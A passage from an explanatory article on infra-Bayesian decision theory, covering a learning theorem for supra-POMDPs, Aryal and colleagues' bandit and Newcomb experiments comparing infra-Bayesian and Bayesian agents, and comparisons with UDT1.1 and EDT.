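The main theorem concerns a pseudocausal problem that the agent faces repeatedly, discounting each later episode by a factor γ. As γ approaches 1, so that distant episodes count almost as much as the present one, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest possible loss in the original problem. A policy that approaches optimality in the supra-POMDP in this limit also does so in the original problem.

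In the proof, the agent follows the optimal policy π* in every episode. Whenever the adversary's forecast makes the agent's loss in an episode higher than it should be, pseudocausality implies that the agent has some chance of contradicting that forecast. Each such episode multiplies the probability that no forecast has been contradicted by at most α, where α < 1 is the same for every episode, so after m such episodes this probability is at most α^m. The adversary can therefore do serious damage in only a limited number of episodes, and these matter less as the agent becomes more patient.

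The theorem alone does not show that an agent will learn the problem, because the supra-POMDP must also be among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy prove that if some agent can learn every hypothesis in a class, an agent that plans optimally for a prior over the class will learn them too. The requirement that some agent can learn them all excludes classes with traps, where an early mistake does permanent damage. Under these conditions, an infra-Bayesian agent learns to take one box, unlike Bell and colleagues' value-based learners.

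The supra-POMDP also has a separate state for every possible forecast policy, so its size grows as fast as the number of policies.

### Experiments with small agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they consider the first working implementation. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always lies at a corner. It compares a finite list of policies.

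The first test checked whether the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian one when its set has a single member. The two agents' results matched exactly on four problems with two slot machines, or "arms".

In the next problem, each arm pays 1 or nothing, and an unknown mechanism resets the chances of winning at every step. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always chooses the first can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some therefore chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second. The experiment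 shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior does worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

A third experiment involved learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky and ordinary probabilities for everything else. Its Bayesian rivals either chose the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world:

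| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Bayesian prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
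| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy agent, because it kept avoiding an arm that was usually harmless. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm added about 9.6 to regret on average. With a loss that large, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it thought a risky world more than about 4% likely. A Bayesian agent therefore did not need an accurate prior to avoid most of the damage, as long as its prior gave a risky world enough probability.

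The Newcomb experiment put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy a forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The expected reward is

V(p) = 10 · [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 10(2a − 1) > 1, or a > 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

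However, they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its model also took the policy as a direct input, so it did not need the Nirvana device. The result confirms that the program can choose the best policy from a correct model, which UDT1.1 does by definition. Aryal and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and leave for later problems with several steps, large sets of hypotheses and continuous states.

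### Compared with UDT1.1

When the agent has a single, fully specified policy-dependent environment, the 2020 version makes the same choice as UDT1.1, including in the controversial cases. In Bomb, for example, it would take the box with the bomb whenever UDT1.1 would.

The two rules differ when the agent is unsure which environment it faces. In the coin example, suppose a UDT1.1 agent assigns Copy a probability of 0.6. Saying what the coin shows is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, and always saying "tails" is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. So the UDT1.1 agent says what the coin shows, while an agent with Knightian uncertainty always says "tails".

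Worst-case choice can also leave an agent indifferent between paying and refusing. Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it faces the original mugger or the opposite predictor, which rewards people who would refuse the demand. Paying gains nothing from the opposite predictor and refusing gains nothing from the original mugger, so both policies gain nothing in the worst case. A UDT1.1 agent would instead decide based on how likely it thinks each predictor is.

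Slepnev's proof-searching agents were fully specified before infra-Bayesianism, so Kosoy's claim that nobody had formally defined updateless decision theory by then is too strong. But those agents reason from source code they are given and do not learn from experience. An infra-Bayesian agent only needs a hypothesis under which the forecasts come true. It does not have to work out which parts of the world run or imitate its algorithm, as a TDT agent does when it draws its graph.

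Some readers have asked why not keep Bayesian probabilities and change only the decision rule. One said that in Newcomb's problem, the Nirvana device seems to have the same effect as using EDT and assigning zero probability to wrong forecasts. A defender of infra-Bayesianism agreed, but replied that the two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay.

This reply does not work against UDT with a Bayesian prior, which also pays. The defence in that case is that a Bayesian prior cannot contain a complete and accurate model of a world more complex than the agent. Kosoy considers predictors a special case of this, because an agent cannot fully predict something that is predicting it. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the unknown parts of such a world unspecified and still have a guaranteed minimum.

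This advantage makes no difference in the standard problems. Both theories start from the same e(π, h), which already specifies how the forecast depends on the policy, so neither agent has to model how the predictor works. The advantage would matter for an agent that has to learn about a predictor from an incomplete model. Aryal and colleagues tested learning and predictors in separate experiments, but none of their experiments combined the two.
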